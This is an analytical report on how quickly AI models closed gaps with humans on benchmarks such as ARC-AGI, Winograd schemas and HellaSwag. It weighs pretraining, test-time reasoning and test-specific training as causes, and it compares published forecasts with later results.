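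ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 faced a large, organised effort to solve them from their first day, which ARC-AGI-1 did not. How much this shortened the time they lasted is hard to tell, because the models were improving at the same time. More computing alone evidently didn't bring much faster progress. ARC Prize was surprised that in 2024 scores on its separate leaderboard for large commercial models, which allowed about 1,000 times as much computing, rose at nearly the same pace as scores in the contest.

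Many tests are missing from the table. Ernest Davis's list of commonsense tests had reached 157 by 2022, according to Kocijan and colleagues, and only eight tests of that kind appear above. Researchers tend to follow the tests that other researchers have tried hard to solve, so a forgotten test may have stayed open for years only because nobody ran a new model on it. Famous tests can be neglected too. SWAG has no closure date for general models because developers had moved on to HellaSwag, and WinoGrande's leaderboard stopped taking entries before any general model had clearly closed the test. BLINK and BlindTest, two of the simple picture tests, are missing because the available scores are too old to show whether they have closed.

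### One test, several intervals

Changing the human baseline or the harness can move a closure date by more than a year:

| Test | Baseline and set-up | Closed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Average crowd worker, 60.2% | December 2024 | 61 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two individual testers, 97% and 98% | Early 2026 | About 75 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average participant, estimated at 53% | By early December 2025 | 8 |
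| ARC-AGI-2 | Share of attempted test grids solved, 66% | Early 2026 | About 11 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved each puzzle, 100% | September 2026 | 17 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100%, public games, specialised harness | July 2026 | About 4 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100%, hidden games, Provider Adapter | September 2026 | 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100%, hidden games, Standard harness | Open in December 2026 | More than 8 |

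The 17-month figure for ARC-AGI-2 is based on GPT-6, which OpenAI released on 2 September 2026 and which only just reached the line in ARC Prize's results table. The Decoder called ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 "effectively saturated" when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 was then about 85%, far above the average participant's score but ten points short of the strictest line.

The harness matters most for ARC-AGI-3. On the public games, OpenAI's two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and the harness built by Zeng and colleagues raised it to 95.35%, just above the closure line.

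ARC Prize also changed the human action count it uses to score these games. The count originally came from the second-best player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck, because in at least one level an early choice could put the lowest possible count out of reach. The count now comes from the median player among those who finished.

Suppose five people finish a level in 14, 17, 20, 26 and 45 actions, and an agent needs 25. Its score is (17/25)², or 46%, under the old rule and (20/25)², or 64%, under the new one. The closure date would probably have been the same under the old rule. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter and maximum reasoning, used about half as many actions as the median player on average, which would usually beat the second-best player as well.

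Under most of these choices, each ARC version still lasted less time than the one before. Measured against the average person, the three versions lasted 61, 8 and about 5 months. Measured against the strictest baselines, they lasted about 75, 17 and 5 months, with the last figure using the adapter. The one possible exception is the Standard harness, where ARC-AGI-3 would outlast ARC-AGI-2's 17 months if it stayed open until September 2027.

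### Wider studies of saturation

Studies of larger samples mostly measure saturation rather than closure. A test is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. Ott and colleagues described this pattern in 2022 but, according to Akhtar and colleagues, gave no numerical rule for identifying it. Akhtar and colleagues supplied one, and by that rule nearly half of the 60 tests they studied were saturated.

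Older tests were only somewhat more likely to be saturated. Among tests released within the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. When the researchers considered all the factors together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The raw percentages suggest that many tests saturate early or remain unsaturated for a long time, although the paper describes age as a strong predictor.

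The effect of test size is partly built into the measure. The saturation index estimates uncertainty as if a test of *n* questions had only √*n*. If the best and fifth-best models score 92% and 90%, the index is about 0.98 on a test with 100 questions and 0.78 on one with 10,000, so the larger test counts as less saturated. When the researchers used the full number of questions instead of the square root, only 18.3% of the tests stayed in the same category, although the ranking of the tests changed little.

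The study's finding that hiding the questions made no meaningful difference rests on very few private tests: four in one version of the paper and eight in a copy on a co-author's website. The tests built around tasks easy for humans fit the finding. HellaSwag and WinoGrande kept their test answers secret, but both closed within two years because developers could still train models on tens of thousands of public questions of the same kind. Hiding the answers stops a model from memorising them, but not from learning the style of question. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 closed about two months after the public ones, and even that difference may come from the harness.

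Akhtar and colleagues report that tests written or selected by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age, though they caution that the two groups differ in age overall. They name ARC-AGI as an expert-made test that had stayed unsaturated, but it has since become saturated. In ARC Prize's table, ten model releases from June to November 2026 all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which gives the maximum index of 1. The top five scores on ARC-AGI-2 range from 93.8% to 95.8%, for an index of about 0.96. The Winograd pair also fits poorly with an expert advantage, because the crowd-written WinoGrande closed six months later than the sentences written by Davis and other experts.

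Akhtar and colleagues chose popular tests too. They found 190 tests in 61 reports from major developers. Of these, they kept only those that appeared in at least five reports. They also required a usable leaderboard and left out tests with pictures, so their figures provide little evidence about obscure tests or visual ones such as ClockBench.

Tests that are hard for people have also become saturated. Epoch AI wrote in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had remarkable staying power but was clearly saturated by May 2026. It considers the usual design, text-only questions that are easy to mark and that human experts can answer within hours, to be obsolete. It suggests giving up at least one of these features, or the requirement that experts do better than AI.

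## Pretraining scale or reasoning at test time: what closed the gaps

Two common explanations for why the gaps closed are that developers pretrained larger models on more text and that models learned to work through a question at length before answering. A third, less flattering explanation is that developers trained the models on the test itself or on questions in the same format.

The trick question about the upturned tray of glasses shows how the three differ. Pretraining could supply the fact that glasses fall off a tray when someone turns it over. Test-time reasoning could make a model follow the tray step by step instead of adding up the numbers. Training aimed at the test could give a model hundreds of practice stories in which something tips over. Any of these could change the answer from 13 to 2, so a higher score alone doesn't reveal the cause. But they make different predictions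 about what happens when only one thing changes:

- If pretraining matters, a larger or longer-trained model should score higher with the same fine-tuning and no written reasoning.
- If reasoning matters, the same model should score higher when it reasons for longer.
- If training aimed at the test matters, practice questions should raise the score, and much of the gain should vanish on equally hard questions in an unfamiliar format.

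Developers rarely change only one thing between models, so these predictions are easier to check on the older tests.

### Sentence tests

Written reasoning can't explain the closures of 2018 to 2021, because the models that closed those tests didn't write any. The nearest thing to a controlled experiment on pretraining is the comparison between BERT and RoBERTa. Facebook kept BERT's basic design but trained RoBERTa on about ten times as much text, for longer and in larger batches. It also dropped one of BERT's two training tasks, so the amount of text wasn't the only change. Researchers then fine-tuned both models on the same kinds of question:

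| Test | Fine-tuning questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd sentences | Older pronoun questions | 71.4% | 83% |
| COPA | 500 COPA questions | 76.5% | 87.7% |
| HellaSwag | HellaSwag's own training set | 47.3% | 85.2% |

Better pretraining raised scores by 11 or 12 points on the first two tests. The 38-point gain on HellaSwag overstates how much it helped, because the test's makers had removed the wrong endings that BERT could identify.

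GPT-3 allows a similar comparison by size. OpenAI trained eight versions on the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens, and tested them without fine-tuning. These are four of the eight, with no examples in the prompt:

| Parameters | HellaSwag | PIQA | Winograd | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 33.7% | 64.6% | 66.3% | 52.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 54.7% | 75.1% | 76.9% | 58.7% |
| 13 billion | 70.9% | 78.5% | 87.9% | 67.9% |
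| 175 billion | 78.9% | 81.0% | 88.3% | 70.2% |

Every increase in size raised every score, as the pretraining explanation predicts, but the last one added much less than the first. On PIQA, the last two rows give a rough formula for a model with *N* parameters:

score ≈ 81.0 + 2.2 × log₁₀(*N* / 175 billion)

Under the formula, a model would need to be about 10,000 times larger than GPT-3 to reach PIQA's closure line of 89.9%. UNICORN reached it ten months after GPT-3 with a sixteenth as many parameters, because its developers fine-tuned it on PIQA and similar tests. The formula accounts only for size, but later developers also used more and better training text.

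Pretraining is the best-supported cause of the gaps closing on the sentence tests, and fine-tuning let models first close them sooner, in some cases by years. GPT-4 later closed the gap on HellaSwag without written reasoning or fine-tuning on the test.

Written reasoning would probably have added little to these scores anyway. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) pooled results from more than 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 tests, with and without written reasoning. In the pooled results, reasoning added about 14 points on symbolic tasks, 12 on mathematics and 7 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, nearly all the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the answer.

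Those models are from 2024 or earlier, and most wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked them to. The pattern still makes sense, because deciding what doesn't fit in a suitcase takes one inference, and writing it down helps little, while a grid puzzle has intermediate results worth keeping, such as which rules have already failed.

### GPT-4.5 and the grid puzzles

On ARC-AGI-1, pretraining alone achieved very little, with GPT-4o still at 5% in 2024. The best later test of the pretraining explanation is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as its largest model when it came out in February 2025, and which answers without long reasoning. ARC Prize (2025) tested it for the launch of ARC-AGI-2. The table compares it with other models from the first half of that year, using scores from Chollet and colleagues and ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear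 winner*:

| Model | Long reasoning | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | No | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Grok 3 | No | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini, low | Yes | 16.5% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini, high | Yes | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 35.7% | 8.6% |
| o4-mini, high | Yes | 58.7% | 6.1% |
| o3, high | Yes | 60.8% | 6.5% |

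GPT-4.5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4o, so the extra pretraining helped. But o3-mini, a reasoning model that is much cheaper per token, scored more than three times as high as GPT-4.5, at $0.41 per puzzle against $0.29. The two xAI models each cost about one cent per puzzle, and the smaller one, a reasoning model, scored three times as high as the larger, non-reasoning one.

ARC Prize concluded that o3 had ended the idea of reaching general intelligence through pretraining alone. The ARC-AGI-1 scores support this, but they don't show that longer reasoning is enough. In ARC Prize's tests, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, took 4.2 minutes per puzzle, compared with 0.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but scored only four points higher on the semi-private set. It also found that in spring 2025 most models that wrote a single chain of reasoning stayed near 30%, while o3 at its medium setting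 scored about double that. ARC Prize suspected that better sampling or some other improvement inside o3 explained the difference, but could not check.

Giving o3 more time to reason also helped less than one might expect. The released version scored 53.0% at medium effort and 60.8% at high, and o3-pro scored 59.3% for eight times the price. So whether a model had learned to reason well made a larger difference than how long it reasoned.

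Training on puzzles also complicates the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both trained models on public ARC puzzles, and CompressARC, a tiny model with no pretraining, scored 20% on the public evaluation puzzles, about twice GPT-4.5's score on a different set. Model size is not what closed the test. In ARC Prize's results table, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has less than a sixth of GPT-3's parameters, scored 87.5% in August 2026.

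### The same reasoning, much higher scores

Progress on ARC-AGI-2 is harder to explain by reasoning at test time, because the models that failed it also reasoned. When the test came out, ARC Prize estimated that the early version of o3 might reach 15 to 20% with thousands of dollars of computing per puzzle. The released version of o3 scored 6.5% at $0.83 per puzzle. Less than a year after the test came out, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% at $0.96 per puzzle.

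Prices are an imperfect measure of computing, but a 13-cent difference can't explain a 70-point gap, so the models themselves must have improved. The improvement could have come from better pretraining, from reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for correct answers), or from practice on artificial puzzles, which had clearly helped small models in the contests. Reasoning was probably necessary for the leading commercial models, but a model's ability to reason at length doesn't explain why it scored 77% rather than 6%.

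### Trick questions and pictures

GPT-4.5 did better on the trick questions in SimpleBench, scoring 34.5%, nearly twice GPT-4o's score and slightly more than that of DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length. Between otherwise similar models on that test, size also made more difference than built-in reasoning. Pretraining therefore seems to have mattered more on SimpleBench than on the grid puzzles, which is plausible because its questions depend on everyday facts, such as what happens to glasses on an upturned tray.

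Reasoning still made a clear difference on some questions, including the car wash question. For SimpleBench, the best-supported explanation is a combination of larger models and reasoning. Training on the test is less likely, because its makers keep nearly all the questions private.

For simple picture tests, longer reasoning is the weakest of the three explanations, because it can't recover a detail the model misread. Practice on computer-drawn images is a more promising explanation, but developers have published too little about their training to confirm it. The model that closed the gap on BabyVision also had Python to help.

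### GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning turned off

The most detailed evidence on reasoning comes from the games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses, the Standard one, which keeps only the notes a model chooses to write, and the Provider Adapter, which preserves its working state between moves:

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
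|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra's Standard score rose by 45 points from low to maximum reasoning effort, but more reasoning did not always help. With no reasoning (top row), the model scored twice as high as it did with a little. This difference of 17.7 points is more than twice its standard error, even on cautious assumptions, so it is unlikely to be chance.

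ARC Prize doesn't explain the dip, but it may come from the harness, which carries a model's notes over to the next move but not its private reasoning. With reasoning turned off, a model has to do any working in its notes. At low effort, it may do that working in its private reasoning and lose it. At higher settings, it may reason well enough to make up for the loss, or write better notes.

The adapter scores fit this explanation. Once the software preserved Astra's state, all six reasoning settings scored within about three points of one another. TNW notes that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points, and concludes that the harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. That is right for this model on this test, but every adapter score was close to 100%, so the games were too easy to show how much reasoning might add on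 a harder test.

With reasoning set to "None", Astra still made moves, saw what happened and could write notes. Pressing a key and recording that blue moved the opposite way serves some of the same purpose as a paragraph of private reasoning. Turning reasoning off therefore moved some of the computation into the game. The runs with no reasoning were the most expensive in each harness, probably because Astra needed more moves to finish.

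Memory alone wasn't enough either. In OpenAI's July experiment, similar memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to only 38.3% on the easier public games. In the Standard harness, Astra with no reasoning scored 35.2%, while Sol's best official score was 7.8%. Some change in training between Sol and Astra must explain most of that difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the new model to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without saying how much each contributed. Astra's training may also have included similar games.

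The smaller models' scores also suggest that the games require more capability than the puzzles do. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5, released nine days apart, scored 89.0% and 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On the games they scored 2.8% and 72.4%. ARC Prize's table doesn't give the harness for either score, so different harnesses may explain part of the gap.

For the games, the best-supported explanation is a better-trained model and a harness that kept what the model learned while playing. Long reasoning before each move helped a great deal when the harness discarded that information, but hardly helped when the harness kept it.

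### Why the causes are hard to separate

Pretraining and reasoning also depend on each other. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*. If one mistake spoils the answer, the chance of solving the puzzle is

P(solved) = *p*¹⁰

A model that gets 80% of steps right solves about 11% of ten-step puzzles, and one that gets 95% right solves about 60%. Writing out the steps therefore helps the first model very little. If better pretraining raised accuracy per step from 80% to 95%, a comparison with reasoning turned off might show no progress, while one with reasoning turned on would show a gain of 49 points. Neither pretraining nor reasoning would account for all of that gain on its own.

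GPT-3 already showed a mild version of this effect. Solved examples in the prompt raised the largest version's WinoGrande score by 7.5 points but did nothing for the smallest. *ARC Prize 2025*, by Chollet and colleagues, argues more broadly that 2025 reasoning models are reliable only where their pretraining covers the subject well and their answers can be checked, whereas people can reason about things they know little about. Astra's success in unfamiliar games weakens this claim, unless its training had covered similar games.

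Reinforcement learning makes the effects of pretraining and test-time reasoning even harder to separate. Rewarding a model for reasoning that leads to right answers changes its weights, and those changes remain when reasoning is turned off. Astra with no reasoning is therefore very different from GPT-4.5, although neither writes out long reasoning before it answers. If the rewarded tasks include grid puzzles or small games, the training is also preparation for the test.

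To separate the three causes, a developer would have to train small and large versions of one model, with and without reinforcement learning on reasoning, and with and without ARC-style practice. All eight models would then have to take an equally hard test in a format none of them had seen.

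## What the test makers and their critics predicted

Test makers and their critics have often predicted how soon machines would pass these tests and what passing would mean. Dated scores show who was right about the timing, but after AI has closed a test, people can still disagree about what a high score means.

### Winograd schemas: whether statistics would be enough

In 2012 Levesque and colleagues argued that a large collection of English text would probably not help a program much with their "Google-proof" sentences. They thought it "wildly implausible" that a program could use statistics about "feared" and "advocated" to work out whether "they" meant the councillors or the demonstrators.

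The prediction about text was wrong. RoBERTa, pretrained on a large collection of text, reached 90.1% in November 2019 after fine-tuning on similar questions. The test makers had made an exception for answers posted on the web, but such answers are unlikely to be the main reason the prediction failed, since T5 did nearly as well as people on unpublished questions.

Levesque and colleagues expected the winning programs to store facts in a formal language and reason with them. If statistical methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it", but they also wrote that a system with only statistics, and no knowledge of the world or anything like reasoning, would go against the spirit of the test. RoBERTa's score doesn't show whether it went against that spirit, because that depends on whether patterns learned from text can count as knowledge of the world.

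They also made a strong claim that anything that passed would almost certainly be thinking as people do. They preferred a weaker claim, that it would be behaving in a way we would say shows thinking in people. RoBERTa's score doesn't refute the weaker claim, which implies very little about what goes on inside the machine.

The same paper contains a good argument against relying on a narrow test. Its example is a program that learns to read distorted numbers, like those on website login pages, from an enormous database. Such a program might do as well as people, the makers wrote, but the task could be too limited to support a general conclusion. Their critics thought the same about pronouns. Kocijan and colleagues record five early warnings:

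- **February 2011:** Douglas Hofstadter, in an email to Ernest Davis, predicted "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would win the challenge without any understanding. He feared that a prize would draw clever engineers to one narrow problem.
- **April 2011:** Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it.
- **2012:** Craig Boutilier pointed out that challenges tend to get solved sooner or later, and asked the makers whether a win alone would convince them that a system was intelligent.
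- **2013:** Charles Ortiz was among several researchers who wanted systems to explain their answers as well.
- **2015:** Dan Weld argued that researchers would learn to game any narrow test without real progress in the field.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's makers, conclude that all five were right. The admission is credible because it contradicts the makers' own earlier hopes, but it overstates how right some of the critics were. Hofstadter was wrong about the method. The prize drew few entrants, none came close to winning, and general language models later closed the test. The same kind of pretraining also raised scores on many other language tests, so Weld was wrong to expect a win without real progress.

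Hovy's prediction came partly true. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when his system reached 72.5% in May 2019. The history describes that score as close to human performance, but it was almost 20 points below the usual human score, and a team at the Allen Institute closed the rest of the gap.

The critics' claims about meaning were better supported, since systems that picked the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation. Ortiz's proposal was especially useful because it turned a general worry about understanding into something researchers could measure.

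### HellaSwag: a billion hours of computing

In May 2019 Zellers and colleagues estimated that, unless algorithms improved, a model would need a billion hours of pretraining on one graphics card, an RTX 2080 Ti, to match people on HellaSwag. They plotted the scores of existing models against the hours of pretraining each would have needed on that card, then extended the trend to the human score.

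At ordinary precision, the card can do at most about 13.4 trillion operations per second, so the estimate comes to

10⁹ hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.34 × 10¹³ operations per second ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations

UNICORN scored 93.9% in 2021. It was built on a T5 model whose pretraining took 3.3 × 10²² operations, according to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, about 1,500 times less than the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which scored 95.3% in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is much closer to the forecast.

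The same OpenAI paper gives 5.3 × 10²⁰ operations for the large version of BERT, which scored 47.3%. A line from that score to the human score of 95.6% at 5 × 10²⁵ operations is a rough reconstruction of the forecast:

score ≈ 47.3 + 9.7 × log₁₀(operations / 5.3 × 10²⁰)

| Model | Fine-tuned on HellaSwag | Pretraining operations | Score on the line | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (2019) | Yes | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 56% | 85.2% |
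| UNICORN (2021) | Yes | 3.3 × 10²² | 65% | 93.9% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | No | 3.1 × 10²³ | 74% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | No | 2 × 10²⁵ | 92% | 95.3% |

The line is 29 points too low for both fine-tuned models, even though the original forecast was also based on fine-tuned models. One likely reason is that the test's filter lowered BERT's score, so the line started too low. The general models are much closer to the line, but probably by coincidence, because they had no fine-tuning to raise their scores.

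The conversion to operations is accurate only to within about a factor of ten. Real training runs don't reach a card's peak speed, which would lower the total, but the card is several times faster at lower precision, which would raise it. Zellers and colleagues also converted running times from Google's chips using a method that focuses on how fast data moves through memory. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate. These uncertainties are too small to explain UNICORN's 1,500-fold difference.

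The forecast was a poor guide to how long the test would last. It wasn't strictly wrong, because it assumed no improvement in BERT's training methods, and RoBERTa and T5 improved on them. The WinoGrande and Social IQa papers made similar estimates of how many training questions the models of the day would need, and larger models soon did better with far fewer.

Zellers and colleagues also proposed that once HellaSwag was solved, researchers should build another dataset in exactly the same format and see where models fail. They saw that this depends on a language model that often writes endings people can recognise as wrong. As models get better at writing, their endings become as sensible as the real ones, and the method stops producing wrong answers. The broader idea of reusing a format worked well at least once for the grid puzzles, since ARC-AGI-2 brought scores back down to single digits.

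### ARC-AGI-1: Chollet, Greenblatt and the forecasters

On 11 June 2024, the day ARC Prize announced its first contest, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Francois Chollet whether a large language model might score 80% on ARC within a year (*Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*). Chollet was "pretty skeptical" but didn't rule it out. Six months later, o3 scored 87.5% on the semi-private set.

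Chollet had said in advance that he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting to a task that was truly new to it. In December, in ARC Prize's report on o3, he wrote that o3 could do this. He also wrote that more computing power would not have got GPT-4 to the same scores. GPT-4.5's low score two months later supported this claim. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models without test-time reasoning still did poorly on the first version of the test in March 2026.

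Chollet was therefore wrong about the timing but right that bigger pretraining runs alone would not be enough. His remark in the interview that language models were an "off-ramp" on the path to general intelligence has held up less well, because o3 and the leading commercial systems that followed it are language models with further training in reasoning. Chollet could reply that this training makes them a different kind of system, and he described o3 as searching for programs written in ordinary language.

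He and Patel also disagreed on two smaller points:

- **Seeing the grids:** Patel suggested that models trained on images might do much better. Chollet replied that the grids were easy to read as text and that unfamiliar rules were the real obstacle. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) supports Chollet, since the o3 that did so well in December took only text.
- **Human scores:** Chollet said that average people scored about 85%. Patel doubted that this was typical and wanted someone to repeat the study. LeGris and colleagues later found lower averages, especially on the evaluation puzzles.

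Six days after the interview, Ryan Greenblatt predicted in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that ARC would be one of many tests that "just gets solved by scale". Unlike most people in these debates, he gave probabilities. His forecast was for a team of three top engineers with a year, $10 million of computing and permission to fine-tune GPT-4o, whose system would cost less than $100 per puzzle to run. He gave the team a 70% chance of beating the average crowd worker on the evaluation puzzles and a 35% chance of reaching 85%.

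Nobody is known to have run that experiment. The closest result is o3, which beat the average crowd worker for about $27 per puzzle but needed $4,560 to pass 85% on the semi-private set. It met the condition Greenblatt thought more likely and missed the one he thought less likely, so his probabilities look sensible. "Solved by scale" was only partly right, because o3 needed training in reasoning as well as a lot of computing power, though Greenblatt did say that scaled-up models would need suitable tools and prompting.

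Mike Knoop, who founded the prize with Chollet, told Patel that he expected ARC to take years to solve and nobody to win the grand prize in 2024. He was right under the contest's limits on computing. The best private score in 2024 was 55.5%, and nobody claimed the grand prize in 2024 or 2025. AI reached 85% in six months without those limits.

Public forecasters also expected slower progress than occurred. *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, opened on 24 July 2024. The median forecast was July 2026, with a one-in-four chance of success before late June 2025. The site counted the question as settled on 20 December 2024, the day of the o3 announcement. The question had only four forecasters, so it is weak evidence of what people in general expected.

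A similar question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, had the opposite result. *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* resolved "no" for 1 January 2025. The question limited running costs to roughly $10,000. o3's cheaper run scored 82.8%, about nine puzzles short of 85%, and its expensive run scored 91.5% but exceeded the cost limit.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

In the December 2024 report, Chollet also wrote that the coming second version of the test might reduce o3's score to under 30%, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would still score over 95% without training. In April 2025, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's public release of o3, which scored 1.9% at low reasoning effort and 2.9% at medium.

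This fits the forecast, but the released model differed from the one Chollet had in mind, and OpenAI said it used less computing power. His claim about smart people is also hard to check because the later human study mainly measured average performance.

Some people treated o3's low score as evidence that it lacked general intelligence. After the economist Tyler Cowen declared that o3 was AGI, the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* called the result "conclusive disconfirmation". If general intelligence means being able to learn whatever people can, failing easy puzzles is good evidence against it. Solving them wouldn't prove that a system has it, because the system may still fail at other things people find easy.

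The post also predicted that many people who expected AGI within five years would realise they were wrong, which nobody can check until 2030. AI systems had passed the 66% baseline on ARC-AGI-2 by early 2026, so low scores on that test were no longer useful evidence against AGI arriving that soon.

Traders were right to be cautious about the contest, however. At one point, traders in Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* gave a 9% chance that any team would win the prize by the end of 2025, which required scoring 85% on the second version of the test. The best entry that year scored 24%.

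For the third version, ARC Prize expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI systems, because even a system that solved a game might need much more trial and error than a person. ARC Prize's account of this expectation dates from September 2026, after the expectation had proved wrong. By then, GPT-6 Astra had needed fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels.

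ARC Prize's explanation is that the leading models tend either to understand a game or not. In the mirror game, a model may never finish the level if it doesn't notice that the blue square mirrors the red one. Once it notices, it can plan a short route. Brute-force systems still fit the expected middle case of winning but wasting many moves.

ARC Prize's prediction about harnesses held up better. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that AI companies would build the best general ideas from outside harnesses into their own software, as OpenAI had done with written reasoning in o1. By September, ARC Prize was reporting a separate score for models that used their developers' own memory features. These features show that companies were building general harness tools themselves, but they don't show that the ideas came from outside researchers.

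### Who was right about time and who about meaning

These forecasts were specific enough to compare with later scores:

| Date | Forecast | What AI systems did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A large text collection would not help much with Winograd schemas | Better than forecast |
| 2019 | HellaSwag would take a billion hours of computing | Better than forecast |
| 2019 | WinoGrande would take more than 118,000 training questions | Better than forecast |
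| June 2024 | Chollet: a language model was unlikely to reach 80% on ARC within a year | Better than forecast |
| June 2024 | Knoop: nobody would win the main ARC prize in 2024 | As forecast |
| July 2024 | Metaculus: 85% on ARC by mid-2026 | Better than forecast |
| December 2024 | Chollet: o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | As forecast, and far below 30% |
| 2025 | Manifold: 9% chance of a grand prize by the end of the year | As forecast |
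| Before March 2026 | ARC Prize: AI would need more actions than people | Better than forecast |

AI systems did better than six of the nine forecasts. The three that held up were about a particular model or a contest with tight limits on computing. Most of the others were about what a whole approach could do, so better models and methods that the forecasters had not seen could prove them wrong. The table isn't a fair sample of forecasts, since people are more likely to remember and write about one that failed surprisingly.

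The critics of the Winograd challenge were mostly right about what passing it would mean, but their predictions were easier to get right because they gave no dates or scores. Test makers were also cautious about what success would mean. Chollet said before o3 that solving ARC would not necessarily amount to general intelligence, and ARC Prize said the same about ARC-AGI-3 when it launched the games. Greenblatt criticised the makers for underestimating language models, and he was closer than they were about the timing.

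Chollet proposed that general intelligence will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. So far researchers have kept finding such tasks. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 both came out after he wrote this, and the leading models scored in the single digits on ARC-AGI-2 and below 1% on ARC-AGI-3.
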